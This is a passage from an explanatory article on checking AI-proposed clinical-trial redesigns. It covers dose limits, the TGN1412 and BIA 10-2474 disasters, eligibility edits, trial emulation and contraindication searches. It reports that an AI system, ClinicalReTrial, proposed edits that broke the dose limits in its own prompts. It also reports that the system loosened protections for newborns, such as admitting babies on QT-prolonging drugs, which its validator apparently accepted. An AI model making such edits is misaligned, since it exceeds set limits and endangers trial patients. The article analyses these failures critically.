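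The example's target also cannot be met. It requires that fewer than 10% of patients develop severe liver damage. If toxicity is proportional to dose, meeting that limit requires a dose below 40 mg a day, but meeting the 60% requirement takes at least 60 mg. A language model given these instructions has to break one of them, and nobody can predict which.

A rule in a prompt influences what the model writes but cannot stop it from writing something else. Code can reject every proposal that breaks the rule. For a 28-day schedule, the check takes a few lines:

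```python
original = [100] * 28                      # mg on each day
proposal = [50, 50, 50, 50, 50, 0, 0] * 4  # five days in seven
kept = sum(proposal) / sum(original)       # 0.36
accept = kept >= 0.60 and 1 - kept > 0.30  # False
```

The last line assumes that toxicity depends on the total dose. For some drugs the peak concentration matters more, so splitting a dose can reduce toxicity even if the total stays the same. The code could send those proposals to a pharmacologist instead of rejecting them. The code also needs the schedule as numbers, and a language model that converts it from text can introduce new errors.

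People make the same kind of mistake. Xing and colleagues compare one failed trial with its real successor, in which the sponsor changed an anaemia drug from 0.6 micrograms per kilogram every two weeks to 1.2 every four weeks. They describe this as doubling the dose. Each injection doubled, but the total over four weeks stayed the same. In another trial, ClinicalReTrial proposed giving a sedating painkiller every four hours instead of every six. If each dose stayed the same, patients would receive 50% more a day, and a check of only the size of each dose would miss the increase.

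### When toxicity is not proportional to dose

In the example prompt, the predicted rate of severe liver damage at the 50 mg dose is under 8%, "based on linear dose-toxicity relationship". If toxicity is proportional to dose, halving the dose reduces the rate from 25% to 12.5%, not to under 8%. A steeper curve could produce the lower figure, but it would also make any increase in dose more dangerous.

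A common model of toxicity makes the odds of harm proportional to the dose raised to a power n. The larger n is, the steeper the curve. At 100 mg, a 25% risk means odds of 1 to 3, so at a dose of d mg:

odds = (1/3) × (d/100)ⁿ

| Curve | Risk at 50 mg | Risk at 100 mg | Risk at 150 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| n = 1 | 14% | 25% | 33% |
| n = 2 | 8% | 25% | 43% |
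| n = 4 | 2% | 25% | 63% |

All four curves agree at 100 mg, so a trial that used only that dose can't show which one is right. If the true curve is steep, assuming proportionality underestimates both the benefit of a dose cut and the harm of a dose increase. This matters when ClinicalReTrial raises the dose after a trial finds no effect.

The amount of drug in the blood can also rise faster than the dose. Suppose the body can remove at most 200 mg of a drug a day, and the average blood level is proportional to d/(200 − d), where d is the daily dose. Going from 100 to 150 mg then triples the blood level, and at 200 mg the level never stops rising. The epilepsy drug phenytoin behaves in roughly this way. In another of Xing and colleagues' examples with the same 100 mg dose and liver damage, the sample analysis mentions that the drug's metabolism may saturate at high doses, which is a reason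 not to assume a linear relationship.

A percentage limit on each round of edits can also allow large increases over several rounds. If each round could raise the previous round's dose by 50%, two rounds could produce 2.25 times the original dose without breaking the limit. An automated check should therefore compare every proposal with the original protocol and with the highest dose that patients have tolerated.

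### Two redesigns that matched the sponsor's dose

In two of Xing and colleagues' comparisons with real redesigns, ClinicalReTrial changed the dose in the same direction as the sponsor but left a major problem elsewhere in the design.

The first case involved EXPAREL, a long-acting form of the local anaesthetic bupivacaine. Doctors had injected it into the abdominal wall of patients having lower abdominal surgery, and the trial failed because of harmful side effects, mainly bleeding in the abdomen. The sponsor halved the dose from 266 to 133 mg and switched the operation to tonsil removal. ClinicalReTrial also proposed 133 mg, but kept the abdominal surgery and added exclusions for patients at risk of bleeding.

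Halving the dose reduces the risk of bupivacaine poisoning, but poisoning may not have been the main danger. Xing and colleagues think the bleeding was plausibly linked to the large volume of fluid injected. The system's proposal halved the drug but reduced the fluid only from 60 to 40 mL, and patients would still have had the type of surgery in which the bleeding occurred. A check that compared only milligrams of the drug would have recorded a 50% improvement in safety.

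The second case was brivaracetam, an epilepsy drug. The original trial tested 50 and 100 mg a day while doctors withdrew patients' other epilepsy medicines, and the sponsor stopped it because the drug did not seem to work well enough. The sponsor's next trial tested 100 and 200 mg a day and let patients keep taking their other medicines. ClinicalReTrial also dropped the 50 mg dose and proposed 100 to 200 mg, but it did not change the withdrawal of the other medicines. Patients in its trial would have faced the side effects of a higher dose with less protection from seizures than patients in the sponsor's new trial.

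Both redesigns also broke limits in the published prompts. The EXPAREL proposal halved the dose, although the minimum was 60% of the original, and the Validator accepted it. The brivaracetam proposal doubled the highest dose, although the prompt for trials with no effect calls for an increase of 25 to 50%. But strictly enforcing these limits would have blocked doses that the sponsors chose, so developers should validate such limits before writing them into code.

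The matching doses are weak evidence of the system's skill. Xing and colleagues selected the cases partly because they were easy to interpret, and the sponsors had published both successful trials years before OpenAI trained the underlying model. The system limits its literature searches by date, but this doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

### TGN1412: what the calculations allowed

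In March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells called T cells by binding to CD28, a molecule on their surface. Each man received 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, which came to between 6.8 and 8.8 mg per man.

In *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*, Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) describe what followed. Severe headaches began after about an hour. Within 90 minutes, all six men had a cytokine storm, in which the immune system floods the body with inflammatory signals. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs, failing kidneys and abnormal blood clotting. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. Each infusion had started only ten minutes after the previous one, so most of the men had received the drug before anyone had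 symptoms.

According to *TGN1412*, a history of the drug, the sponsor had based the dose on tests in monkeys, which had received 50 mg/kg for four consecutive weeks without apparent harm. Sims later compared the standard dose calculation with one based on the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL).

| Step | Dose |
|---|---|
| Highest dose without harm in monkeys | 50 mg/kg |
| Human equivalent by surface area (50 ÷ 3.1) | 16 mg/kg |
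| Maximum starting dose with a safety factor of 10 | 1.6 mg/kg |
| Dose the men received | 0.1 mg/kg |
| Starting dose based on the MABEL | 0.001 mg/kg |

The sponsor's dose was 16 times lower than the limit from the standard calculation. The FDA makes an exception for large proteins injected into the blood, converting their doses by weight instead of surface area. TGN1412 was large enough to qualify, so the limit would have been 5 mg/kg, 50 times the dose that nearly killed the men. An automated check that used either calculation would have passed the trial with a wide margin.

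The occupancy formula gives a very different result. A dose of 0.1 mg/kg is 7 mg for a 70 kg man, which produces a concentration of about 18.7 nanomolar in 2.5 litres of blood plasma. TGN1412 occupies half its targets at 1.88 nanomolar, so the share of targets occupied at this dose is 18.7 / (18.7 + 1.88), or about 91%. Later laboratory measurements gave a lower share, roughly 45 to 80%, but that was still far above the 10% that Sims suggests for a drug of this type.

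Researchers could have spotted part of this problem before the trial. Sims also derives a starting dose of about 0.003 mg/kg from experiments published in 2003, in which TGN1412's parent mouse antibody made human T cells multiply. The two antibodies may have differed in strength, so the figure is rough, but it is about 30 times lower than the dose the men received. The FDA's guidance also listed new targets and poor animal models as reasons to increase the safety factor. A language model could have flagged TGN1412 on those grounds, but the sponsor could not have worked out from the flag alone how far to reduce the dose.

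An expert group appointed by the British government concluded that the animal and laboratory studies "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans", even though the sponsor had met the regulatory requirements. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* reports that the UK drug regulator did not concede this in its own final report. According to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*, the experts found no evidence that the reaction had any cause other than the antibody's effect on its intended target.

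The reason monkeys did not react the same way became clearer only later. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers convert animal doses to human ones, attributes the difference to the distribution of CD28 on a type of T cell. *Living in LALA land* adds that researchers seem to have underestimated the role of the antibody's tail, which binds to other immune cells. Applying a safety factor to the monkey results could not have revealed either difference.

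Starting at the MABEL would have lowered the risk from the first dose, but it would not have made the drug safe. As Sims points out, later doses have to reach the active range eventually, so the size of each increase would still have mattered.

### BIA 10-2474: a later dose causes the harm

The harm in the 2016 trial came at a later, higher dose, not at the starting dose. The trial tested BIA 10-2474, a drug from the Portuguese company Bial that was meant to relieve pain by blocking an enzyme called FAAH. Healthy volunteers in Rennes, France, first took single doses that rose from 0.25 to 100 mg, and later groups took up to 20 mg a day for ten days. None had serious side effects. The next group took 50 mg a day, and on the fifth day one man fell ill with fatal brain damage. *EMA Revises Guideline on Risk Identification and Mitigation of First-in-Human* (2017), an article by the law firm Van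 Bael & Bellis, reports that one volunteer died and five others were seriously injured, and that the trial prompted the EMA to revise its guideline.

An expert committee convened by the French drug regulator found that 50 mg was 10 to 40 times the dose that should have blocked the enzyme completely. It also criticized the jump from 20 to 50 mg. The committee thought the most likely cause was the drug acting on something other than its intended target, an effect possibly made worse as the drug built up over several days.

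Whether a check would have rejected the 50 mg dose depends on the rule it used. The repeated dose had doubled from one group to the next, from 2.5 mg to 5, 10 and 20 mg. A rule that allowed the dose to double at most would have rejected 50 mg but accepted 40 mg, and nobody knows whether 40 mg would have been safe.

The revised EMA guideline also recommends that repeated doses not normally produce more exposure than volunteers have already had from single doses. This might not have helped, because if exposure is proportional to dose, 50 mg a day gives less daily exposure than a single dose of 100 mg. The peak level would also be lower, unless the drug built up to more than twice its peak after the first 50 mg dose.

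A limit based on the drug's target would have stopped the trial much earlier. The EMA now asks sponsors to take into account the dose at which a drug fully blocks its target, above which more of the drug should bring no further benefit. The committee estimated that this dose was between about 1 and 5 mg for BIA 10-2474. There was therefore little reason to give volunteers 50 mg, even without knowing that the drug could damage the brain. The EMA lets sponsors go higher if they can justify it, so a person still has to judge the justification.

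For some drugs, even a cautious dose based on animal results can be fatal. Fialuridine, an antiviral drug, caused liver failure in a 1993 trial in which five people died and two needed liver transplants. According to *Beyond Body Weight*, studies in several animal species had shown no sign of the danger, because the damage depended on a transport protein specific to humans. The liver failure appeared only after weeks of treatment, and earlier, shorter trials had not revealed it. If an AI system extended treatment with such a drug from four weeks to six months without changing the daily dose, a check on the daily dose would not detect the extension.

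## Checking changes to who may enrol

An edit to the eligibility criteria can make an unchanged dose dangerous. Software can easily detect that a limit has moved, but predicting how the drug will affect newly eligible patients is much harder because earlier trials usually excluded them.

### Widening and narrowing the population

A population shift is a change in the mix of patients enrolled, and earlier safety data may not describe the new mix. For the invented blood-pressure tablet, lowering the minimum kidney function from 60 to 45 mL per minute widens the population by admitting patients whom the original protocol would have turned away, while raising it to 75 narrows the population.

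Widening the entry criteria is more obviously dangerous than narrowing them, because everyone who qualifies under narrower criteria would also have qualified before, so the earlier data at least include people like them. But narrowing can still raise the average risk. Suppose 80% of a trial's patients have mild disease and a 2% risk of serious harm, and the other 20% have severe disease and a 12% risk. The average risk is 4%. If the sponsor restricts the trial to severe cases because a benefit is easier to detect in them, the average risk triples to 12%.

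Many edits to eligibility criteria admit some patients and exclude others. Changing the age range from 18–65 to 40–80, for example, excludes younger adults and admits older ones. A program can measure both effects by applying the old and new criteria to the same set of patient records and listing the people who qualify under only one version. An increase from 2,000 eligible patients to 2,500 could result from removing 100 and adding 600, in which case newcomers make up 24% of the eligible population. The comparison also shows the joint effect of several small edits, each of which might look harmless alone.

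### The missing safety data

When a trial excludes people with heart disease, it collects no data on what the drug does to them. The designers may have excluded them because of evidence that the drug strains the heart, or only as a precaution. Either way, a search of the trial's results for harm to heart patients will find none.

Once a new group is in the trial, the overall results can hide what happens to it. Suppose newly admitted patients make up 20% of those enrolled and face a 15% risk of serious harm, while everyone else faces 5%. The average for the trial is:

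0.20 × 15% + 0.80 × 5% = 7%

If the sponsor plans to pause the trial once 10% of patients have suffered serious harm, this average will not normally trigger a pause, even though the newcomers face three times the risk of the other patients. In a trial of 200 people, about 14 would suffer serious harm, including six of the 40 newcomers. The average would reach 10% only if newcomers made up half the trial.

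A small trial can miss the risk to patients who are eligible only because of an edit. If ten of a trial's 50 patients are newly eligible and each has a 15% risk of serious harm, there is about a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) that none of the ten is seriously harmed. A useful check therefore needs a separate risk estimate for newly eligible patients. Earlier trials of the drug can't provide one, so it has to come from pharmacology, similar drugs or health records.

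### A redesign for newborns with jaundice

The clearest real example is one of Xing and colleagues' comparisons between ClinicalReTrial and a sponsor, involving stannsoporfin, an experimental drug for jaundice in newborns. Jaundice develops when bilirubin, a yellow pigment from broken-down red blood cells, builds up in the body. Very high levels can damage a baby's brain. Doctors usually treat jaundice with phototherapy, which uses light to convert bilirubin into forms the body can remove. Stannsoporfin blocks an enzyme the body needs to make bilirubin.

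InfaCare Pharmaceutical's phase 2 trial enrolled babies at risk of haemolytic disease, in which red blood cells break down too fast. Their bilirubin had to be below the level at which doctors start phototherapy. An experimental injection was hard to justify to parents whose babies did not yet need treatment. The company stopped the trial "to redefine study population", and Xing and colleagues class it as a failure of enrolment.

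ClinicalReTrial proposed eleven edits, and the table compares some of them with the sponsor's next trial. The reward is the gain in predicted success that the system attributes to an edit.

| Criterion | Failed trial | ClinicalReTrial's edit | Reward | Sponsor's redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that prolong the QT interval | Excluded | Admit if the prescriber confirms | +0.021 | Excluded |
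| Birth weight | At least 2,500 g | At least 1,800 g | +0.019 | At least 2,500 g |
| Length of pregnancy | 35–43 weeks | Extend down to 28–34 weeks (three edits) | Not listed | 35–43 weeks |
| Family history of long QT or porphyria | Excluded | Admit | Not listed | Excluded |
| Haemolytic disease | "At risk" | Require incompatible blood types and bilirubin of at least 9 mg/dL, or a confirmed diagnosis and at least 6 mg/dL (two edits) | +0.005 for the better of the two | Blood-type incompatibility with a positive antibody test, or an inherited enzyme deficiency |

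The QT interval is the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover electrically. Drugs that lengthen it can cause a fatal heart rhythm, and a newborn can't report palpitations or faintness. Porphyria is a group of disorders that can make the skin dangerously sensitive to light, and stannsoporfin reacts to light. Premature and underweight babies face different risks from bilirubin than full-term babies. At least six of the eleven edits would have loosened one of these protections, and the edit with the highest reward admitted babies on QT-prolonging drugs. The prescriber's confirmation offered some protection, but a prescriber who knows the baby's other medicines well may know very little about how an experimental drug affects the heart.

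The sponsor kept all these protections and increased the exclusion criteria from 4 to 25. It enrolled only babies with laboratory evidence of haemolysis who already needed phototherapy, and gave every baby phototherapy within 30 minutes of the injection, so no family had to risk their baby going without treatment. ClinicalReTrial's two edits on haemolytic disease came closest to this approach, but they ranked seventh and eleventh of the eleven edits by reward.

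Xing and colleagues do not report the Safety Validator's decision on each edit, but it probably accepted all eleven stannsoporfin edits. They write that every edit passes the Validator before it receives a reward, and in another case they mark a rejected edit as "pruned" and give it no reward. The stannsoporfin edits all have either a reward or a place in the ranking by reward. This inference would be wrong if the software did not follow the published description.

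No trial enrolled babies under the edited criteria, so nobody knows how many the edits would have harmed. There is still good evidence against the edits, because the sponsor needed to recruit more easily and could have relaxed the same limits, but it kept them and added 21 more exclusions.

A rule that blocked every change in the trial population would also have blocked the sponsor's redesign. The failed trial had excluded babies with bilirubin above the phototherapy threshold, and the new trial enrolled only those babies. They were sicker but had more to gain from the drug, and the sponsor added treatment and exclusions suited to them. A check that compares only the old and new limits would detect the change but would not show whether the sponsor had justified it.

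### When the change harms the results

Some changes to eligibility mainly make a trial's results less informative. Xing and colleagues give an example involving Mircera, a drug that treats anaemia by stimulating the body to make red blood cells. Roche's trial in kidney-transplant patients had failed to recruit enough people. The trial admitted only patients who had taken no drug of this type for three months, a gap known as a washout. ClinicalReTrial proposed admitting patients who had taken such a drug more recently, as long as their haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, was stable. The edit received a reward of +0.010. The sponsor kept the washout when it redesigned the trial.

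Without the washout, the trial can underestimate how well Mircera works. Suppose Mircera raises haemoglobin by 2 g/dL in patients who start without treatment. A patient already stable on a similar drug may show no change after switching, even if Mircera works equally well. If half the patients are like this, the average rise is only 1 g/dL, and the drug looks half as effective as it is. The patients may be no worse off medically, but they have accepted the risks and burdens of a trial that can't give a clear answer.

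The same mistake can also endanger people. The sponsor required haemoglobin below 10 g/dL, but two other edits in this case redefined anaemia, one as below 12–13 g/dL and the other as 10 to 13.5 g/dL. Drugs of this type raise the risk of strokes and blood clots when doctors use them to reach high haemoglobin levels, so patients who start at 12 face more risk for less benefit. The second definition would also have excluded everyone the sponsor's new trial was meant to treat.

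### Testing criteria on past patients

Trial emulation offers a way to get data on people whom earlier trials excluded. Researchers use health records to imitate a trial that was never run. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* describes two steps, which the epidemiologists Hernán and Robins set out: specify the protocol of the trial you would ideally run, then reproduce each part of it as closely as the records allow. To check an eligibility edit, researchers would:

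1. write the protocol with the edited criteria, the treatments to compare, the start and length of follow-up, and the outcome;
2. find past patients who met the criteria and started one of the treatments;
3. adjust for differences between the treatment groups;
4. compare the outcomes, then repeat the analysis with the original criteria.

The third step is necessary because doctors chose each patient's treatment instead of assigning it at random. Suppose 1,000 fit patients have a 5% risk of serious illness and 1,000 frail patients have a 20% risk. The drug has no effect on either group, but doctors give it to 80% of the fit patients and only 20% of the frail ones.

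| | Fit | Frail | Total ill | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 800 (40 ill) | 200 (40 ill) | 80 of 1,000 | 8% |
| Did not take it | 200 (10 ill) | 800 (160 ill) | 170 of 1,000 | 17% |

The drug appears to halve the risk. To correct this estimate, researchers estimate each patient's chance of receiving the treatment they received, and weight the patient by one divided by that chance. Frail patients had a 20% chance of taking the drug, so each one who took it counts as five people, while each fit patient who took it counts as 1.25. The weighted rate is then 12.5% in both groups, which correctly shows no effect. The method works here because the researchers know who was frail.

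Trial Pathfinder, which Liu and colleagues published in 2021 for lung-cancer trials, uses emulation to select which criteria to keep. It repeats the emulation with different sets of criteria and estimates how much each criterion changes the drug's measured benefit. This estimate is the criterion's Shapley value, the average change from adding it across every possible order of adding the criteria.

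Suppose a trial has criteria A and B, and the outcome is the rate of flare-ups on the drug divided by the rate without it, so a lower ratio is better. The ratio is 0.65 with neither criterion, 0.60 with A alone, 0.70 with B alone and 0.62 with both. Adding A changes the ratio by −0.05 if A comes first and by −0.08 if it comes second. A's Shapley value is the average of these changes, −0.065. For B, the changes are +0.05 and +0.02, which average +0.035. The method keeps A and drops B. It would drop B even if B excluded people with heart disease, because the calculation counts only flare-ups.

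In *Data-driven trial design*, Pfizer researchers Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026) applied a modified version to two trials of dupilumab, an antibody for asthma and the chronic lung disease COPD. They used a US database with the health records of more than 82 million people to compare patients who started dupilumab with patients on standard inhalers.

| | COPD | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria in the real trial | 47 | 38 |
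| Criteria the researchers could reproduce | 29 | 21 |
| Criteria the method kept | 9 | 10 |
| Patients who met all reproduced criteria | 4,333 | 115,761 |
| Patients who met the kept criteria | 118,739 | 219,580 |
| Flare-up ratio in the real trial | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Flare-up ratio with all reproduced criteria | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Flare-up ratio with the kept criteria | 0.35 | 0.43 |

Dropping 20 of the 29 COPD criteria made 27 times as many patients eligible. Makgoeng and colleagues' own figures do not support their claim that the estimated benefit changed by less than 10%. In COPD, the ratio fell by 31% compared with the emulation that used all the criteria, and by 55% compared with the real trial. In the emulation with fewer criteria, dupilumab prevented an estimated 65% of flare-ups, compared with 23% in the trial. Part of this gap arises because the method keeps only the criteria that make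 the drug look more effective.

A more basic limitation of the study as a safety check is that it measured flare-ups, not side effects. Makgoeng and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may consider a criterion necessary for safety even when the emulation supports dropping it. *Optimizing Clinical Trial Protocols Using EHR-Derived Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) describes a related approach that uses Mayo Clinic records to find groups of heart-failure patients who responded well or badly to the drug dapagliflozin, then turns their characteristics into eligibility criteria. To check safety with either method, researchers would have to make serious harm the outcome they measure.

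### How EmulatRx automates the work

EmulatRx, the system from Weill Cornell, uses five language-model agents to emulate a trial. One coordinates the work, one extracts the protocol from trial registries, one finds matching patients in the records, one supplies medical knowledge, and one runs the statistics. Weill Cornell Medicine announced in July 2026 that the system had reproduced many known treatment effects, in conditions from septic shock to Parkinson's disease. It also identified treatments that helped one group of patients but posed risks to another, the kind of result an eligibility check needs. The announcement gives no error rates.

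Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *TrialGenie*, give more detail about what appears to be an earlier version of the system, with the same five agents and largely the same researchers. They tested it on intensive-care records. Using GPT-4o, the system found 42 of the 43 medical concepts in the criteria of five trials, but made 12 errors when turning the 37 criteria into database queries. Seven were syntax errors, which usually stop a query from running, so someone would notice. In the other five, it linked a criterion to the wrong medical code or left a concept out, which can select the wrong patients without warning. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a check that counts newly admitted patients depends on correct queries.

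The researchers also created artificial patients for whom they knew the drug's true effect. When the drug halved the death rate, the system estimated a 37% cut, and when the drug doubled the rate, the system estimated a 75% rise. The estimates were in the right direction but understated both the benefit and the harm, even though the data included everything that had influenced treatment.

The results on real patients were mixed. For the heart-failure drug nesiritide, the system's main analysis found a 27% lower rate of harm, while a second analysis found almost no effect at 30 days. The real trial, ASCEND-HF, had found no significant effect on deaths or readmissions. For hydrocortisone in septic shock, the system estimated a 20% higher death rate among 1,153 patients, just short of statistical significance. Li and colleagues say this did not match the original trial and suggest the effect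 may depend on which patients receive the drug. Another possible explanation is that doctors gave hydrocortisone to the sickest patients, who were already more likely to die.

### What health records can't show

An unmeasured confounder is something that affects both treatment and outcome but is missing from the records. In the example of the fit and frail patients, frailty would be an unmeasured confounder if nobody had recorded it. Researchers could not then calculate the right weights, and the useless drug would still appear to halve the risk.

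The correction can be large even when the records are good. *Enhancing evidence-based care using trial emulation in electronic health records* (Ryan, Keogh and colleagues, 2026) compared two types of diabetes drug in UK primary care. During follow-up, 4.2% of people who started empagliflozin died, compared with 13.4% of those who started the alternative. Without any correction, empagliflozin would appear to prevent more than two-thirds of deaths. After the researchers accounted for length of follow-up, age, other illnesses, medicines and test results, the death rate was only 24% lower with empagliflozin. Most of the apparent benefit came from differences between the groups, and the records may have missed other differences.

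When a change widens eligibility, treatment records tend to understate the risk to the newly eligible patients. Doctors who know that a drug is risky for people with weak kidneys will give it mainly to those they expect to cope, so the records make the drug look safer for the whole group than it is.

Makgoeng and colleagues tried to rule out such errors with E-values. An E-value estimates how strongly an unmeasured confounder would have to be linked to both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result completely. If R is one divided by the flare-up ratio:

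E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

For COPD, the E-value rose from 3.3 with all the reproduced criteria to 5.2 with only the kept ones. Makgoeng and colleagues take this as a sign that dropping criteria did not increase confounding. But the E-value rises whenever the ratio moves further below 1, whatever the reason, so it would have risen by the same amount if confounding had caused the ratio to fall from 0.51 to 0.35.

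A better test is to compare an emulation with a real trial before extending it to new patients. Habibdoust and Song (2025), in *TrialCalibre*, propose a system of agents that would measure the gap between the two and use it to correct a second emulation. In a simple version for COPD, the real trial's ratio of 0.77 is 1.5 times the emulated 0.51, so researchers would multiply the second emulation's 0.35 by 1.5 and get 0.53. This assumes that the error is the same size in the newly admitted patients, and no trial of those patients exists to confirm it. According to *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025), emulation can approximate random assignment but can't replicate it, an underlying limit the paper calls "irreducible".

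Emulation also fails for the kinds of patients who rarely or never get the drug. Ryan and colleagues left out people with a history of pancreatitis or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, because doctors rarely give them drugs like empagliflozin. The exclusions were sensible, but an edit that removed either one from a trial would admit these people. Weighting does not solve the problem, because if one such patient in 1,000 received the drug, that patient would count as 1,000 people and the estimate would depend almost entirely on one person's outcome.

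The dupilumab study is an example. The drug blocks two signals that the immune system uses to fight parasitic worms, and both trials excluded people with parasitic infections. Among the 2,600 COPD patients in the database who had started dupilumab, none had a recorded parasitic infection. Because doctors had already followed the exclusion, dropping it would add nobody to the treated group and barely change the result, and the exclusion would look unnecessary.

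A new drug has no past users. Makgoeng and colleagues say their approach suits marketed treatments that many ordinary patients have already taken. Stannsoporfin was in phase 2, so no emulation could have tested whether it was safe for babies on QT-prolonging drugs. A reviewer could still have used records to find how often babies between 1,800 and 2,500 g develop heart-rhythm problems without the drug, and which medicines they usually take. That would help in judging how vulnerable the new group is, but not how much risk the drug would add.

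### The case for broader criteria

Excluding people from a trial does not protect them if doctors later prescribe the drug to them. In Ryan and colleagues' study, 83% of the people who started empagliflozin would not have qualified for the trial that established its benefit. Doctors were treating most of them without direct trial evidence about people like them.

Excluding a high-risk group from a trial can cause more harm than admitting it would have. Suppose a sponsor excludes a group with a 15% risk of serious harm, regulators approve the drug, and 10,000 people from that group take it. About 1,500 would suffer serious harm, many of them before anyone noticed a pattern. If the trial had admitted 40 people from this group, about six would have suffered serious harm under close supervision, and the trial might have revealed the problem. The argument for admitting such a group is strongest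 when doctors are likely to prescribe the drug widely, and weaker if the approved label would keep the exclusion and doctors would follow it.

Narrow criteria also slow enrolment and make participants less like the people who will use the drug. Makgoeng and colleagues calculated an index of how well each group represented ordinary patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity. With the smaller set of criteria, the index rose from 0.12 to 0.31 for COPD and from 0.12 to 0.58 for asthma.

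Ryan and colleagues found no evidence that empagliflozin's effect on deaths differed between people who would have qualified for the trial and people who would not. About 70% of the people in the study failed to qualify because they did not have established heart or artery disease. The trial required such disease, probably because patients who have it suffer more heart attacks and strokes, which makes a benefit easier to detect. The finding therefore mainly supports relaxing requirements of this kind, and is much weaker evidence for relaxing exclusions that exist because the drug could injure someone.

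Some enrolment restrictions protect nobody. In one of Xing and colleagues' cases, a trial of eye drops after cataract surgery, patients had to put off surgery on their other eye until the study ended. The sponsor removed this requirement when it redesigned the trial, and ClinicalReTrial proposed the same change. A screen that rejected every loosened criterion would have blocked this change.

Where an exclusion does protect people, a sponsor can relax it in stages. For the blood-pressure tablet, the sponsor could wait until the first patients had tolerated the drug. It could then admit a small group with a kidney function of 45 to 59, give them a lower dose and more frequent blood tests, and count harm to them separately. An AI system could write these conditions into its edit, and a screen could reject any edit that loosened a safety exclusion without them. ClinicalReTrial's edit for babies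 on QT-prolonging drugs required only the prescriber's confirmation.

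## Contraindications and the use of drug and disease databases

A contraindication is a condition or another medicine that makes a drug too dangerous for a patient. Some trial exclusions are precautions, while others reflect a danger that doctors have documented. When an AI system proposes dropping an exclusion, an automated screen can search drug labels, databases and research papers for a contraindication that justifies keeping it. This search is much less informative for an experimental drug than for one that doctors have prescribed for years.

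### Absolute and relative contraindications

An absolute contraindication rules out a drug however much the patient might benefit. The acne drug isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, for example, so doctors must not give it to pregnant women. With a relative contraindication, a doctor may still prescribe the drug, often at a lower dose or with extra tests, if the expected benefit outweighs the risk. Mildly reduced kidney function is a relative contraindication to ibuprofen, which can reduce blood flow to the kidneys.

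In a protocol, an absolute contraindication should exclude a patient, while a patient with a relative one can be admitted under conditions such as weekly blood tests. A screen will reject edits that would be safe with monitoring if it treats every contraindication as absolute, and could admit patients whom the drug is likely to injure if it treats them all as relative.

### What each source records

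| Source | What it records | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drug label | Approved uses, doses, contraindications and warnings | The company files changes with the regulator, which can also demand new warnings |
| DrugBank, a curated drug database | How a drug works, how the body processes it, its toxicity and its interactions | Curators add information from labels and papers |
| Disease database | Diagnostic criteria, symptoms and risk factors | Its maintainers revise it; the one in ClinicalReTrial comes from a 2025 research project |
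| PubMed abstracts | Summaries of individual studies | New ones appear daily, and old ones usually stay even if later studies contradict them |

US rules require companies to list only known hazards, not theoretical ones, in a label's contraindications section. A label may therefore lack a contraindication because nobody has studied the drug in the relevant patients. An experimental drug has no approved label. The closest equivalent is the investigator's brochure, in which the sponsor collects its animal and human results. The brochure is usually confidential, so a public database won't contain it, but the sponsor could use it in its own screening.

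General medical text is a poor substitute for drug labels for checking contraindications. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) compared how well text covers the uses and contraindications of the same 574 drugs, and found that it covers contraindications less well. Because language models learn from such text, the paper recommends consulting labels and structured databases for safety questions. In its tests on small models, consulting FDA labels raised accuracy by 15.8 percentage points when the label stated the relevant fact.

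A screen should also save the date of each database search and the text it found, because the same search can give a different answer a month later. The publishers of Lexicomp and Medscape, two tools that check for drug interactions, update them continuously without version numbers, according to *Potentially Clinically Relevant Drug–Drug Interactions in Oncology Patients Receiving Chronic Opioid Therapy*. Xing and colleagues do not explain how they keep ClinicalReTrial's copies of its databases current.

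### Exact lookup and similarity search

The simplest database check is an exact lookup. Software converts the drug and the condition into standard codes and searches a table for a row that contains both. In the World Health Organization's classifications, the blood-pressure drug labetalol is C07AG01 and asthma is J45. If the table lists that pair as a contraindication, the screen rejects an edit that would admit people with asthma to a labetalol trial. The result is the same every time, and the software can distinguish a drug with no listed contraindications from one that is missing from the table.

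Exact lookup fails when software can't match the protocol's wording to a code, as may happen with an exclusion for "any history of wheezing". Even with the right codes, a table that lists J45 (asthma) won't match J45.3, the US code for mild persistent asthma, unless the software is set up to count J45.3 as part of J45.

Similarity search copes better with varied wording. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The software converts the query in the same way and finds the closest passages. A common measure of closeness between a query q and a passage p is the cosine similarity:

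(q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top line is the sum of the products of the two lists' corresponding numbers. Each term on the bottom is the square root of the sum of one list's squared numbers.

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose each had only two, one for labetalol and one for breathing problems. A query about labetalol and asthma is (3, 4). A passage warning that labetalol can narrow the airways is (4, 3), so its similarity to the query is 24/25, or 0.96. A passage about labetalol in pregnancy is (5, 0) and scores 0.60. But a passage reporting that labetalol caused no breathing problems could be (3, 4), the same as the query, and score 1. The score mostly reflects a passage's subject, not whether it reports a danger. A basic similarity search also returns the closest passages even if none is relevant.

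### How ClinicalReTrial searches

ClinicalReTrial's Safety Validator uses similarity search, in six steps.

1. While assessing an edit, the language model identifies something it needs to know and searches for it with a short query, such as "labetalol toxicity".
2. An embedding model converts the query into numbers. The system uses BioBERT for the drug and disease databases and PubMedBERT for research abstracts from 1975 to 2025. Both are language models trained on biomedical text.
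3. FAISS, a search library from Meta, finds the passages with the nearest embeddings.
4. A filter removes passages that are only loosely related to the query.
5. A date limit restricts the search of abstracts, so that the system can't find out how the trial it is redesigning turned out.
6. The language model reads the remaining passages and accepts or rejects the edit.

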